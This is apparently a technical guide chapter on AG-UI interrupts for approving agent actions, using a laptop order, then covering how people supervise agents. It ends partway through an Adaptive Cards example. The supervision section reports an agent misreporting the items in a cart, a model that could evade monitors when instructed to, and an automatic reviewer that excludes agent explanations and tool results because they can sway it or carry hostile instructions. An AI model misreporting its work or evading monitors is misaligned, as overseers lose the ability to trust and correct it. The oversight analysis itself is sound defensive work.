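A client can't send anything during a run, so an AG-UI server that needs the employee's approval ends the run with an interrupt outcome that lists the open questions. The front end later starts a new run on the same thread with the answers in its input.

Ending the run suits slow decisions. If the employee has to ask a manager about the budget, a connection held open until the manager replies two days later will probably break. With an interrupt, the manager can answer then from a phone, as long as the application has stored the conversation and the question where the phone can load them. CopilotKit's *Headless Interrupts* explains how to put the question in a dashboard or a side panel without showing a chat. MCP has a similar pause called elicitation, and A2A has an "input-required" state for tasks.

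The drawback is that the server has to rebuild its work when the answer arrives, and by then the offer may have changed. A manager who approves 1,200 euros on Thursday may be approving a price from Tuesday that is out of date. An open interrupt also blocks the conversation. AG-UI's *Interrupts*, the guide for developers, requires every new input on the thread to deal with the open questions, and the server must report an error if it doesn't. The employee therefore can't ask "why this supplier?" and then approve. They would have to refuse or abandon the request first, and the agent would have to propose the order again. This is awkward for anyone who wants to decide carefully, though an application can get around it by taking the question in a second thread or by showing the agent's reasons next to the approve button.

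A server can also pause by calling a frontend tool, such as one that opens a confirmation box. According to AG-UI's changelog, the success outcome of such a run can list the unanswered call in its `pendingToolCallIds` field. CopilotKit's *Pausing the Agent for Input* recommends a tool when the model decides whether to ask, and an interrupt when the code must always stop at a given point. A purchase calls for an interrupt, because the model may not call the confirmation tool.

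### What an interrupt contains

Each interrupt can have eight fields, of which only the first two are mandatory.

| Field | Contents | Laptop order |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | Identifier that the answer must repeat | `int-1` |
| `reason` | The kind of question | `tool_call` |
| `message` | Text for the person | "Order 3 laptops?" |
| `toolCallId` | The tool call that needs a decision | `call-2` |
| `responseSchema` | The expected form of the answer, as a JSON Schema | Yes or no, and edited arguments |
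| `expiresAt` | The deadline for an answer | Friday at 17:00 |
| `metadata` | Extra data for the agent's framework | A checkpoint identifier |
| `subagentRunId` | The subagent that raised the question | Absent |

AG-UI defines three standard reasons for interrupting a run. `tool_call` concerns a proposed tool call, `input_required` asks for missing information such as a delivery address, and `confirmation` asks a yes-or-no question without a tool call. Frameworks can add their own reasons. A front end that doesn't recognise a reason must still show the question, using the interrupt's message and schema. The *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, an earlier AG-UI design, allowed only one interrupt per run, with no deadline and no schema for the answer.

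The message is separate from the tool call's arguments and can differ from them. If the message lists three laptops but the arguments contain 30, an employee who reads only the message approves 30. CopilotKit's example shows only the message, or "Approve this action?" if there is none. The example in TanStack's *Overview* is safer because it builds the question from the arguments.

### Approving two laptops instead of three

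Suppose the employee tells the agent to go ahead with its recommendation. In the second run, the model calls `place_order` for three laptops at no more than 1,200 euros each. The server streams the call but does not execute it. It then sends snapshots of whatever state and messages the next run will need, and ends the run:

```json
{
  "type": "RUN_FINISHED",
  "threadId": "thr-7",
  "runId": "run-2",
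  "outcome": {
    "type": "interrupt",
    "interrupts": [{
      "id": "int-1",
      "reason": "tool_call",
      "message": "Order 3 laptops at up to 1,200 EUR each?",
      "toolCallId": "call-2",
      "responseSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "approved": { "type": "boolean" },
          "editedArgs": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
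              "item": { "type": "string" },
              "quantity": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 },
              "maxUnitPrice": { "type": "number" }
            },
            "required": ["item", "quantity", "maxUnitPrice"]
          }
        },
        "required": ["approved"]
      },
      "expiresAt": "2026-12-04T17:00:00Z"
    }]
  }
}
```

Because the schema includes `editedArgs`, the front end may let the employee edit the order. The employee changes the quantity to two and approves. The front end then starts the third run with the input below, which omits the messages and the state for brevity:

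```json
{
  "threadId": "thr-7",
  "runId": "run-3",
  "resume": [{
    "interruptId": "int-1",
    "status": "resolved",
    "payload": {
      "approved": true,
      "editedArgs": { "item": "laptop", "quantity": 2, "maxUnitPrice": 1200 }
    }
  }]
}
```

The server places the order and reports the result under the identifier of the original tool call:

```json
{"type":"TOOL_CALL_RESULT","messageId":"msg-4","toolCallId":"call-2","content":"Ordered 2 laptops, total 2400 EUR"}
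```

It does not send the tool call again with the new quantity. Anyone who checks the purchase later therefore needs three records:

| Record | Where to find it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposal | `TOOL_CALL_ARGS` in `run-2` | Three laptops |
| The employee's decision | `resume` in the input of `run-3` | Approved, with the quantity changed to two |
| The outcome | `TOOL_CALL_RESULT` in `run-3` | Two laptops ordered for 2,400 euros |

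A company can easily lose the second record, because it comes from the front end and not the event stream. A log of events alone would show a proposal for three laptops and an order for two, with nothing to explain the difference. The server can prevent this by copying the run input into the field AG-UI provides for it in `RUN_STARTED`. The records also have no standard field for the approver's name, so the application has to add it from its own login system.

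The edited arguments replace the original ones. If a form sent only `{"quantity": 2}`, the server must not fill in the rest from the agent's proposal, so the order would have no item and no price limit. The missing item would probably cause an error, but if `place_order` treats the price limit as optional, the company could pay any price. The schema above prevents this by requiring all three fields. AG-UI's example, which lets a person edit an email, doesn't require any of the email's fields, so a schema that copied its pattern would accept the incomplete order.

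### Answers, refusals and deadlines

The new run must deal with every open interrupt from the previous one. Suppose the agent has also proposed three docking stations, which need approval from the IT department. The employee can't have the laptops ordered first, because the front end must send both answers together. CopilotKit's software collects the answers and submits them once the last one arrives. If two people have to decide, the application must also store the first answer until the second arrives.

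A refusal counts as an answer, so its status is `resolved`, like an approval's, and its payload contains `"approved": false`. The other status, `cancelled`, means the person abandoned the question without answering. In TanStack's *Migration*, a refusal can include a reason such as "Policy limit", which the model could use to look for a cheaper laptop. An abandoned request gives the model no such information, and AG-UI's September draft lets the server decide how this affects the rest of the job. AG-UI's guide treats a cancelled tool call as not executed.

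Front ends can fail to distinguish refusing a request from abandoning it. CopilotKit's example has an "Approve" button and a "Cancel" button, and "Cancel" abandons the request. If an employee clicks it to refuse, the log will record that they never answered. A purchasing application should have a separate button for refusing.

CopilotKit also leaves it to the server to check an answer against the schema. AG-UI recommends that clients check it before sending and makes the server's check optional. If neither checks, a form might send the text `"false"` instead of the value `false`. Python and JavaScript count any non-empty text as true in a simple condition, so careless server code would treat the refusal as an approval.

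After the deadline, nobody can approve the request. The September draft doesn't prescribe a format for the deadline and leaves the client to judge whether it has passed. A phone with a slow clock could therefore send an approval too late, and under AG-UI's guide the server must answer it with an error. The guide also forbids clients to submit a resume entry after the deadline, or to send any new input without a resume entry. Taken literally, these two rules would block the thread permanently. The September draft avoids this by requiring the client to abandon an expired request, after which the conversation can continue.

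The guide and the draft also disagree about answers to an interrupt that the server doesn't recognise, which can happen if the server has restarted and lost its list of open requests. The guide requires an error, and still did in late November, almost two months after AG-UI released version 1.0. Under the draft, the server should ignore the answer, warn the developer and continue the run. Version 1.0 has a specification page on interrupts, and the specification is authoritative on behaviour, so developers should settle the question there. Neither rule allows the server to place the order, but an error seems better for approvals, because an employee who has just clicked "Approve" and sees the agent working again will probably assume that the laptops are on their way.

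### Replaying or restoring the agent's work

When the answer arrives, the server can replay, rebuilding the agent's situation from the messages and the state. Alternatively, it can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the program at the point where it stopped. AG-UI allows both and requires them to produce the same observable behaviour, so the server must send the snapshots before it ends the interrupted run, even if it also saves a checkpoint.

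LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, does something in between. A LangGraph program consists of functions called nodes, and LangGraph saves a checkpoint between them. When a node calls the function `interrupt()`, the program stops. On resume, LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs the node again from its first line. This time, `interrupt()` returns the person's answer and the node continues. A badly arranged purchasing node might look like this:

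```python
def purchase(state):
    pay_deposit(360)                         # runs again on resume
    answer = interrupt("Order 3 laptops?")   # stops, then returns the answer
    if answer["approved"]:
        place_order(answer.get("editedArgs", state["order"]))
```

The first pass pays a deposit of 360 euros and stops at the question. After the employee answers, the second pass pays another 360 euros before it reaches the line that reads the answer. The company pays both deposits even if the employee refuses the order. Moving the payment below `interrupt()` prevents the duplicate deposit and ensures that the company pays nothing until someone has approved it.

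Code that only reads data can also cause trouble here. If the node looked up the price before asking the question, it would look it up again on resume and might get 1,260 euros, although the employee had approved 1,200. The price limit in the approved arguments protects against this if `place_order` enforces it.

According to AG-UI's guide, its LangGraph adapter sends an older custom event called `on_interrupt` by default, and developers have to switch on the standard interrupt outcome. The maintainers left it off because older clients stop resuming when they receive the standard form. But a client that supports only the standard form could ignore the custom event and treat the run as a success, without showing the employee the question. CopilotKit's software reads both forms. With the older one, its cancel function closes the question on the screen but sends nothing to the agent.

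### Making sure that one approval places one order

Suppose the employee taps "Approve" on a phone and loses the connection before the result arrives. Without confirmation that the server received the approval, the phone sends it again. The company should still get only two laptops. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and AG-UI requires this of resumed runs. If a second input has the same thread, interrupt, status and payload as the first, the server must be able to process it safely. The run identifier doesn't have to match, so a server can't rely on it to recognise a repeat.

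AG-UI lets developers decide how to handle repeated approvals. The purchasing server could keep a table of interrupts and mark `int-1` as used before it places the order. It has to check and mark the entry in a single database operation, because otherwise two copies of the approval might both pass the check before the entry is marked. When a repeat arrives, the server looks up `int-1` and returns the stored result.

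If the server crashes after marking the interrupt, however, it can't know on restart whether the supplier received the order. Many payment and ordering systems handle this by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the buyer sends with the order. If the server sends `int-1` as the key and later repeats the order with the same key, the supplier's system recognises the duplicate and returns the original order. If the supplier's system doesn't support such keys, someone has to ask the supplier whether the order arrived.

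AG-UI's rule covers only identical answers. If the employee approves two laptops in one browser tab and three in another, the payloads differ, and the server should accept the first answer and reject the second. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the double deposit in the LangGraph example, because the first payment happened before the employee had answered. A payment that must stay above the question in the code needs its own idempotency key.

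### When an approval proves little

TanStack advertises that a server using its approvals needs no database, because it can work out from the message history in the run input which tool call was waiting. The example in TanStack's documentation uses this mode to approve a money transfer. But elsewhere TanStack warns that because the list of pending requests comes from the client, this mode offers no replay protection and no guarantee that an action happens exactly once.

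Someone who can send requests to such a server could make up a history in which the agent proposed ordering 30 laptops, and attach an approval. The server can check that `place_order` exists and that 30 is a valid number, but not whether the agent proposed the order. Anyone with a copy of a genuine approval could also send it again and place a second order, since the server has no record of the first.

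If the employee is allowed to order 30 laptops anyway, they gain little by forging the agent's proposal. The weakness matters when the company relies on the approval to show that a second person agreed, or that the order came from the agent. It also matters when an attacker has taken over the employee's browser.

The most direct remedy is for the server to keep its own record of what it proposed. Genkit, an open-source framework from Google, compares each answer with the session's history. According to Genkit's *Agent interrupts*, an answer must match a tool request that caused a pause, and a tool that runs after an approval must use exactly the input the agent proposed. This protects the server from forged answers if the server stores the history. Requiring the exact input also rules out approval with edits, so the employee would have to refuse the order for three laptops and ask for a new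 proposal for two. AG-UI allows edited arguments, so the server has to check the new order as carefully as one the employee had typed into a form.

A client could also skip the approval and send a false tool result claiming that the order had already gone through. AG-UI now lets a server mark a tool as one that only the server executes, so an honest client won't make up a result for it. But the mark is "not an authorization credential", according to AG-UI, so the server still has to validate the decision and reject any result that a client sends for such a tool.

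### Signed answers

Another remedy is a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given piece of data. If anyone changes the data, the signature no longer matches. TanStack already attaches a hash (a short fingerprint) of the response schema to some interrupts, to match an answer with its request. But anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't prove where the data came from.

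Before pausing, a server without a database could sign the thread, the interrupt, the proposed arguments and the deadline, and put the signature in the interrupt's metadata. When the browser sent back the history, the server could confirm that it had proposed three laptops. It would still need a record of used interrupts to stop someone from sending the same approval twice.

The employee's device could also sign the answer. AG-UI added metadata to resume entries, with the example of a signature that proves nobody has tampered with the human decision. It doesn't specify who holds the key, which algorithm to use or what the signature must cover. For the laptop order, the signature should cover the interrupt's identifier, the decision and the edited arguments. If it covered only `"approved": true`, software between the phone and the server could change the order from two laptops to 20 without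 invalidating the signature.

The key also needs protection. If the web page can use it freely, a malicious script in the page can sign orders too. A key in the phone's secure hardware that requires a fingerprint for each signature is much harder to abuse. Even then, the signature shows only that someone used the key to approve those arguments, not what was on the screen or whether the employee read it.

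CopilotKit says its standard functions send no metadata, so developers who use them can't send such a signature that way. They could put it in the payload instead, or write their own code to resume the run. A company that controls both the purchasing application and the server can stop replay more simply by storing a list of open and used requests. Signed answers are more useful when approvals pass through another company's software, or when the company may later have to prove who approved an order.

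## What people can see of an agent's work, and whether it helps them supervise

Even a signed approval shows only that someone agreed to an order, and the employee can judge the order only by what they know about it. Suppose the request for three laptops doesn't mention that they must be new. The agent searches for laptops in any condition and recommends refurbished ones at 1,200 euros each. The search argument `"condition": "any"` appears in the event stream minutes before the agent asks for approval, so an employee who sees and understands it could stop the search.

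### What reaches the screen

According to AG-UI's September draft, the user sees only the agent activity that the stream carries. The stream may leave out some of what the agent does, because the server's developer decides which optional events to send.

| Material | What the employee might see | What can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | "Compare offers" | Any stage the developer didn't label |
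| Tool calls | `search_offers` with `"condition": "any"` | Work the server does without reporting a call |
| Tool results | Six offers | Suppliers the search didn't cover |
| Plans | A checklist with three of five items ticked | Whether the agent kept to it |
| Subagents | Which subagent ran a search | Subagents the server doesn't identify |
| Reasoning | "Comparing price and delivery time" | The model's full reasoning |

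The front end's developer then decides what to show. One application might print the search arguments in full, while another shows a spinner labelled "Searching suppliers", and both would comply with AG-UI. But under the protocol, an application must not present an action as approved by the user when it wasn't, and developers are asked to log enough for a later audit. According to the draft, the protocol can't enforce either duty.

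*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 62.6% described agents as partly or conditionally transparent and 27.1% as transparent, while 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee asked for a permanent place to look up which permissions were active and how the agent was using files and information, which a scrolling chat doesn't provide.

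### Reasoning that the application can't read

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. AG-UI has separate events for this text, so an application can display it apart from the conversation, usually collapsed, or hide it altogether. What arrives is often a summary, because some model providers keep the original private. The original can travel alongside in encrypted form:

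```json
{"type":"REASONING_START","messageId":"think-1"}
{"type":"REASONING_MESSAGE_START","messageId":"sum-1","role":"reasoning"}
{"type":"REASONING_MESSAGE_CONTENT","messageId":"sum-1","delta":"Comparing price and delivery time."}
{"type":"REASONING_MESSAGE_END","messageId":"sum-1"}
{"type":"REASONING_ENCRYPTED_VALUE","subtype":"message","entityId":"sum-1","encryptedValue":"q7Zk0..."}
{"type":"REASONING_END","messageId":"think-1"}
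```

When the client returns the encrypted value with the next run's input, the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. The value can also belong to a tool call and may record why the agent chose that call's arguments. That explanation would be especially useful to an employee who wondered about `"condition": "any"`, but the front end can't read it.

This arrangement is useful when customers don't allow a provider to keep their data, because the encrypted value lets the reasoning survive between runs without anyone storing it in readable form. It also keeps the detailed reasoning from users, which matters because, according to AG-UI, reasoning routinely contains material the agent's side chose to leave out of the answer, such as another department's budget. But a developer can satisfy the protocol with a summary that conveys nothing about the reasoning. In CopilotKit's example, the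 user sees "Processing your request securely..." while the detailed reasoning goes into the encrypted value.

Who encrypted the reasoning affects whether investigators can read it later. In CopilotKit's example, the application's server encrypts it, so a company that kept the key and the encrypted value could read the reasoning. If the model's provider encrypted it, the company would have to ask the provider. The client can also lose its copy of the encrypted value, because a message snapshot that leaves the value out deletes it.

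### An action and the reason given for it

A stored tool call and its result are evidence of what the agent requested and what came back. An explanation the model writes, such as "I chose this offer for its price and delivery time", may not describe how it made the choice. The model might have picked the offer because it was at the top of the list. The company could test this by rerunning the comparison several times with the offers in a different order. If the model keeps recommending whichever offer is listed first, its stated reason is wrong or at least incomplete.

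An agent's description of its own actions can be wrong too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a session with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. According to the log, the agent had put three items in a restaurant's shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained two. A purchasing application should therefore rely on the supplier's confirmation for the number of laptops ordered and treat the agent's closing message as commentary.

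Safety researchers have hoped to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's full chain of thought, which developers can do even when users can't. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra showed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, or how much a model's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour, compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, if the developer finds the full text less revealing than before, an employee shouldn't rely much on a one-line summary of it.

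Anthropic built an automatic reviewer for Claude Code, its coding agent, using a second model that checks actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to approve something it shouldn't, and tool results, which may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorised. This suggests that a fuller account doesn't always help a reviewer, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the tool results, and a person may read them differently from a model.

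### How well people find errors

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of how people check an agent's work, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. It showed them the plan, a description of each action, summaries, screenshots and the live browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most commonly because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

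Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers built three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's actions, a text used citations to link claims to screenshots, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the agent's wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so these figures can't establish which one is best. Participants' explanations for their mistakes may be more informative. Many said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable.

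The refurbished laptops would pass that test easily, because "Search six suppliers, compare price and delivery, recommend the best offer" is how a competent buyer would work. A list of assumptions would be more useful, because the employee can reject "the laptops may be refurbished" at a glance. But the agent has to recognise that it made an assumption before it can list it. In these studies, the researchers wrote the lists themselves from the agent's trace.

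For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with a version of the original display. Their accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original, a difference of two judgements out of 48. With the new display, they were quicker when they correctly identified a wrong answer, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect this was because of the green check marks, which repeated the agent's own claim that it had met a requirement. With so few participants, the estimates are rough. Many participants also redid the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.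 An employee who has to repeat the supplier search to check it gains little from using an agent.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a fault that the checks missed in the other two. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of 71 hidden faults. They submitted faulty code in the other 43 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

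Participants who found a hidden fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing. This makes it hard for a company to measure from its logs how carefully people supervise, because reading closely and not paying attention produce the same record. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. If purchasing is similar, the company should have its orders checked by someone who knows laptops, even if a colleague uses the agent more often.

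### Noticing an error in time

The argument for streaming an agent's work is that it lets people intervene before an error does harm. To do so, a person must notice the error, understand it and act in time. If, for illustration, each step had a 70% chance of success, the person would prevent about a third of the errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). Because all three steps must succeed, a better display may achieve little when the person has no time to react.

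In the case of the refurbished laptops, streaming can help because the employee has time to notice the mistake. If the wrong search condition appears in the first minute and the agent needs ten minutes to reach a recommendation, the employee has nine minutes to spot it. Stopping early would save most of the search, although AG-UI itself has no message for requesting a stop. But if the server lets the agent place orders without asking, the arguments of `place_order` may appear on screen only a fraction of a second before the server executes the call. Nobody can read three lines and press a button that fast, so a purchase needs a pause before it is executed.

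Even with nine minutes available, the employee may not be watching. Eight of the twelve participants in the opening Magentic-UI study wanted to do something else while the agent worked. Only two noticed the agent's assumption that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the time. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

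People intervene in agents' work, and those with more experience do so more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a large set of Claude Code sessions. It counts a turn as lasting from when Claude starts working until it stops. Users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% occurred because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

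Over the same range of experience, people also used full automatic approval more often, from roughly 20% of sessions among newer users to over 40% by about 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but an interruption shows only that someone reacted to something, and Anthropic's figures don't include errors that nobody interrupted. Claude also sorted the interruptions by reason, so the percentages depend on its judgement. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so watching a coding agent is often easier than watching a ten-minute supplier search.

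Some researchers think people should take part in an agent's work instead of watching it. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tests this with PISTA, an agent that divides its work into steps the user can inspect and change. The study compared PISTA with an ordinary agent in an experiment with 16 people, and reports effects on the results of the task and on how well participants understood it. It concludes that oversight requires people to participate in decisions as they arise, and that better review afterwards isn't enough. A purchasing agent, for example, could ask "new or refurbished?" before it searches. But a person who takes part in every step loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

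### When people approve everything

If the agent pauses before each action, the employee has time to read but may stop reading, which researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; the company's earlier figure was 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. It is more important to know how people respond to harmful commands.

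Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

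In Anthropic's breakdown, the testers caught only six commands that the automatic reviewer had let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands (89.6%), about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone.

The result needs some caution because Anthropic was justifying its decision to make automatic review the default, and the testers had no code or data of their own to lose. People are probably more careful with their own files, though perhaps not much more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py`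 looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

A purchasing prompt could fail in the same way. If it shows `place_order("LT-4471-R", 3)`, only someone who knows the supplier's catalogue will realise that the R stands for refurbished. "Order 3 refurbished laptops for 3,600 euros" takes no longer to read. Yet *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in products were a single-line raw command. The more informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, accompanied file edits and plans.

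People seem to pay more attention to plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of these rejections must be matters of taste, and a plan is more likely than a single command to need changes. But asking people about a plan makes sense, since a plan concerns what they want. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it.

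However, a user who approves the plan still needs to approve the purchase. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al., 2025) studied 248 people who used agents for six everyday tasks, including flight bookings and credit card payments, in a simulated environment. It reports that agents worked well when the plan was good and users were involved where necessary during execution, but that plausible-looking plans easily led people to misplace their trust. A plan to "recommend the best offer" wouldn't have mentioned refurbished machines, because the mistake arose later, when the agent filled in the search arguments.

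Speed is the main argument against frequent approvals. Anthropic says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Developers who chose the mode may already have differed from the rest, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work. Still, a supervisor who has to approve every search will eventually stop reading the requests or switch them off. In the laptop example, one informative question before the order would probably protect the company better than twenty along the way.

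### One person, many agents

If an agent requests approval every five minutes and a proper check takes 30 seconds, one agent would take up six minutes of its supervisor's hour, and ten would take up all of it. Long before that point, the supervisor would have to check less carefully or keep agents waiting. A supervisor can follow even fewer agents through live streams, because nobody can read ten of them at once.

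Summaries reduce how much a supervisor has to read, but they can leave out the important detail. "Found three laptops within budget" would be a correct summary of the refurbished offer, but it omits that the laptops are refurbished. A supervisor with ten agents needs a line for each that highlights assumptions, requirements the agent couldn't confirm, and money it is about to spend. Participants in the second Magentic-UI study wanted the display to distinguish information the agent hadn't found from information that contradicted a requirement, and the researchers added this to the final version. If a supplier's page doesn't mention a laptop's condition, a question mark is more accurate than a tick.

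Alerts work when something has visibly failed, but they don't seem to keep people watchful for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults when the preceding task had a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group is very small and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Showing people what they had missed may help more. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks. They resolved 51% of the hidden faults afterwards, compared with 28% before, while their confidence stayed about the same. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

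The remaining option is to ask people only about actions that seem risky. In May, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described such screening as the only method that might provide both security and few prompts, and found no product that used it. Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for many Claude Code users in August, comes close. Its reviewer lets most actions through and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer alternative. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

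This design spares people many false alarms. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. At those rates, if ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. A supervisor alerted to every blocked action would find about five out of six alerts unnecessary and would probably start dismissing them.

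In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", for example, the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the code's history. A reviewer could make the same mistake in purchasing, by taking an employee's "go ahead" to a recommendation for three laptops as consent to buy refurbished ones. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed commercial agents and found that users often have little or no control over the automatic reviewer, which may also be their only alternative to constant prompts.

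The agent can also decide when to ask. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Letting the agent decide when to ask takes little of people's attention, but it depends on the agent recognizing when it is unsure. For example, an agent that assumed "laptop" included refurbished machines, without considering that the user might want only new ones, wouldn't ask.

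*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents weakens, over time, the abilities that oversight requires. One of Dissanayake's interviewees said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because the AI wrote everything. A buyer who hasn't compared laptops for two years may no longer recognize a suspicious price. One remedy the paper suggests is having a second person review consequential actions. A company could require this for orders above a certain amount, but it would gain little if each person assumed the other had read the order carefully.

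Checking orders afterwards scales better than watching them, because the checker can take a sample and has no deadline. If 5% of the company's orders contained an error such as the refurbished laptops, a random sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one. By then the laptops may have arrived, so orders that the supplier won't take back still need approval first. But a check can reveal that the agent always searches for `"condition": "any"`, which the company can then correct once for all its agents. The checker needs the search arguments and the supplier's confirmation to see this, because the agent's summary may describe each of these orders as three laptops within budget.

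## Earlier systems for remotely drawn interfaces

Before AI agents used forms and charts, companies had two reasons to send parts of a screen from a server. A company might want its approval form to appear inside Microsoft Teams, because its managers spend the day there, or it might want to change a screen in its own mobile app without publishing a new version and waiting for people to install it. In both cases, the server can describe the screen as data, and the installed application draws it with components it already has. Some of these systems have been in use for years, so their records include problems that have had little time to appear in newer agent protocols.

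### Server-driven UI

The second approach is server-driven UI. *Rapidly Iterating Across Platforms Using Server-Driven UI* (Kelly, 2019) describes how Airbnb kept adding products, such as restaurants and events, and rebuilding nearly the same reservation screen for each. Its engineers then had the server send a list of typed rows, such as a title, a map, or a set of actions. The web, Android and iOS apps each match a row's type to their own component. Adding a new kind of reservation requires only a change on the server, as long as the existing row types suffice.

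Airbnb's later system, the Ghost Platform, divides a response into sections, screens and actions. According to InfoQ's *Airbnb Server-Driven UI* (2021), sections group related content, screens define where it goes, and actions handle taps on it. Each section also has a key, separate from its data, that selects how to draw it. A purchasing app could use such a key to show the same laptop order as a full card on one screen and a single line on another.

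Yelp had to keep two apps consistent across four platforms. Yelp's *CHAOS* (2024) describes a system in which a layout lists the identifiers of its components, and components list the identifiers of their actions, so the server can send an action once and use it in several places. Yelp uses the system for its business owners' support page. During an outage, Yelp can show a notice on every platform by changing one backend service.

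These systems are hard to update because people keep using old versions of an app. When Yelp added a style setting to its button, `chaos.button.v1` became `chaos.button.v2`, and Yelp's servers use a file that lists the first app release able to draw each type. Yelp's *Keeping Server-Driven UI Consistent Across Platforms* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which the app sends a label such as `android@23.0` with its request. The server looks up what that release can draw and converts newer components to older versions it supports. If the new button accepts text with links and the old one accepts only plain text, the conversion produces plain text. A developer has to write each conversion, and the default is an error until they do.

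Yelp can do all this because it owns both the server and the apps. Displaying a card in another company's application is harder.

### An approval as an Adaptive Card

Adaptive Cards is Microsoft's format for such cards. In Microsoft's *Adaptive Cards Overview*, the author of a card owns the content and the host owns the look. The author chooses from general values for sizes and colours, which the host turns into its own style, and the format allows no program code. A card that asks a manager to approve the laptop order could look like this:

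```json
{
  "type": "AdaptiveCard",
  "version": "1.4",
  "fallbackText": "Order ord-81 needs your approval. Open the purchasing app.",
  "body": [
    { "type": "TextBlock", "text": "Order 3 laptops at 1,200 EUR each?" },
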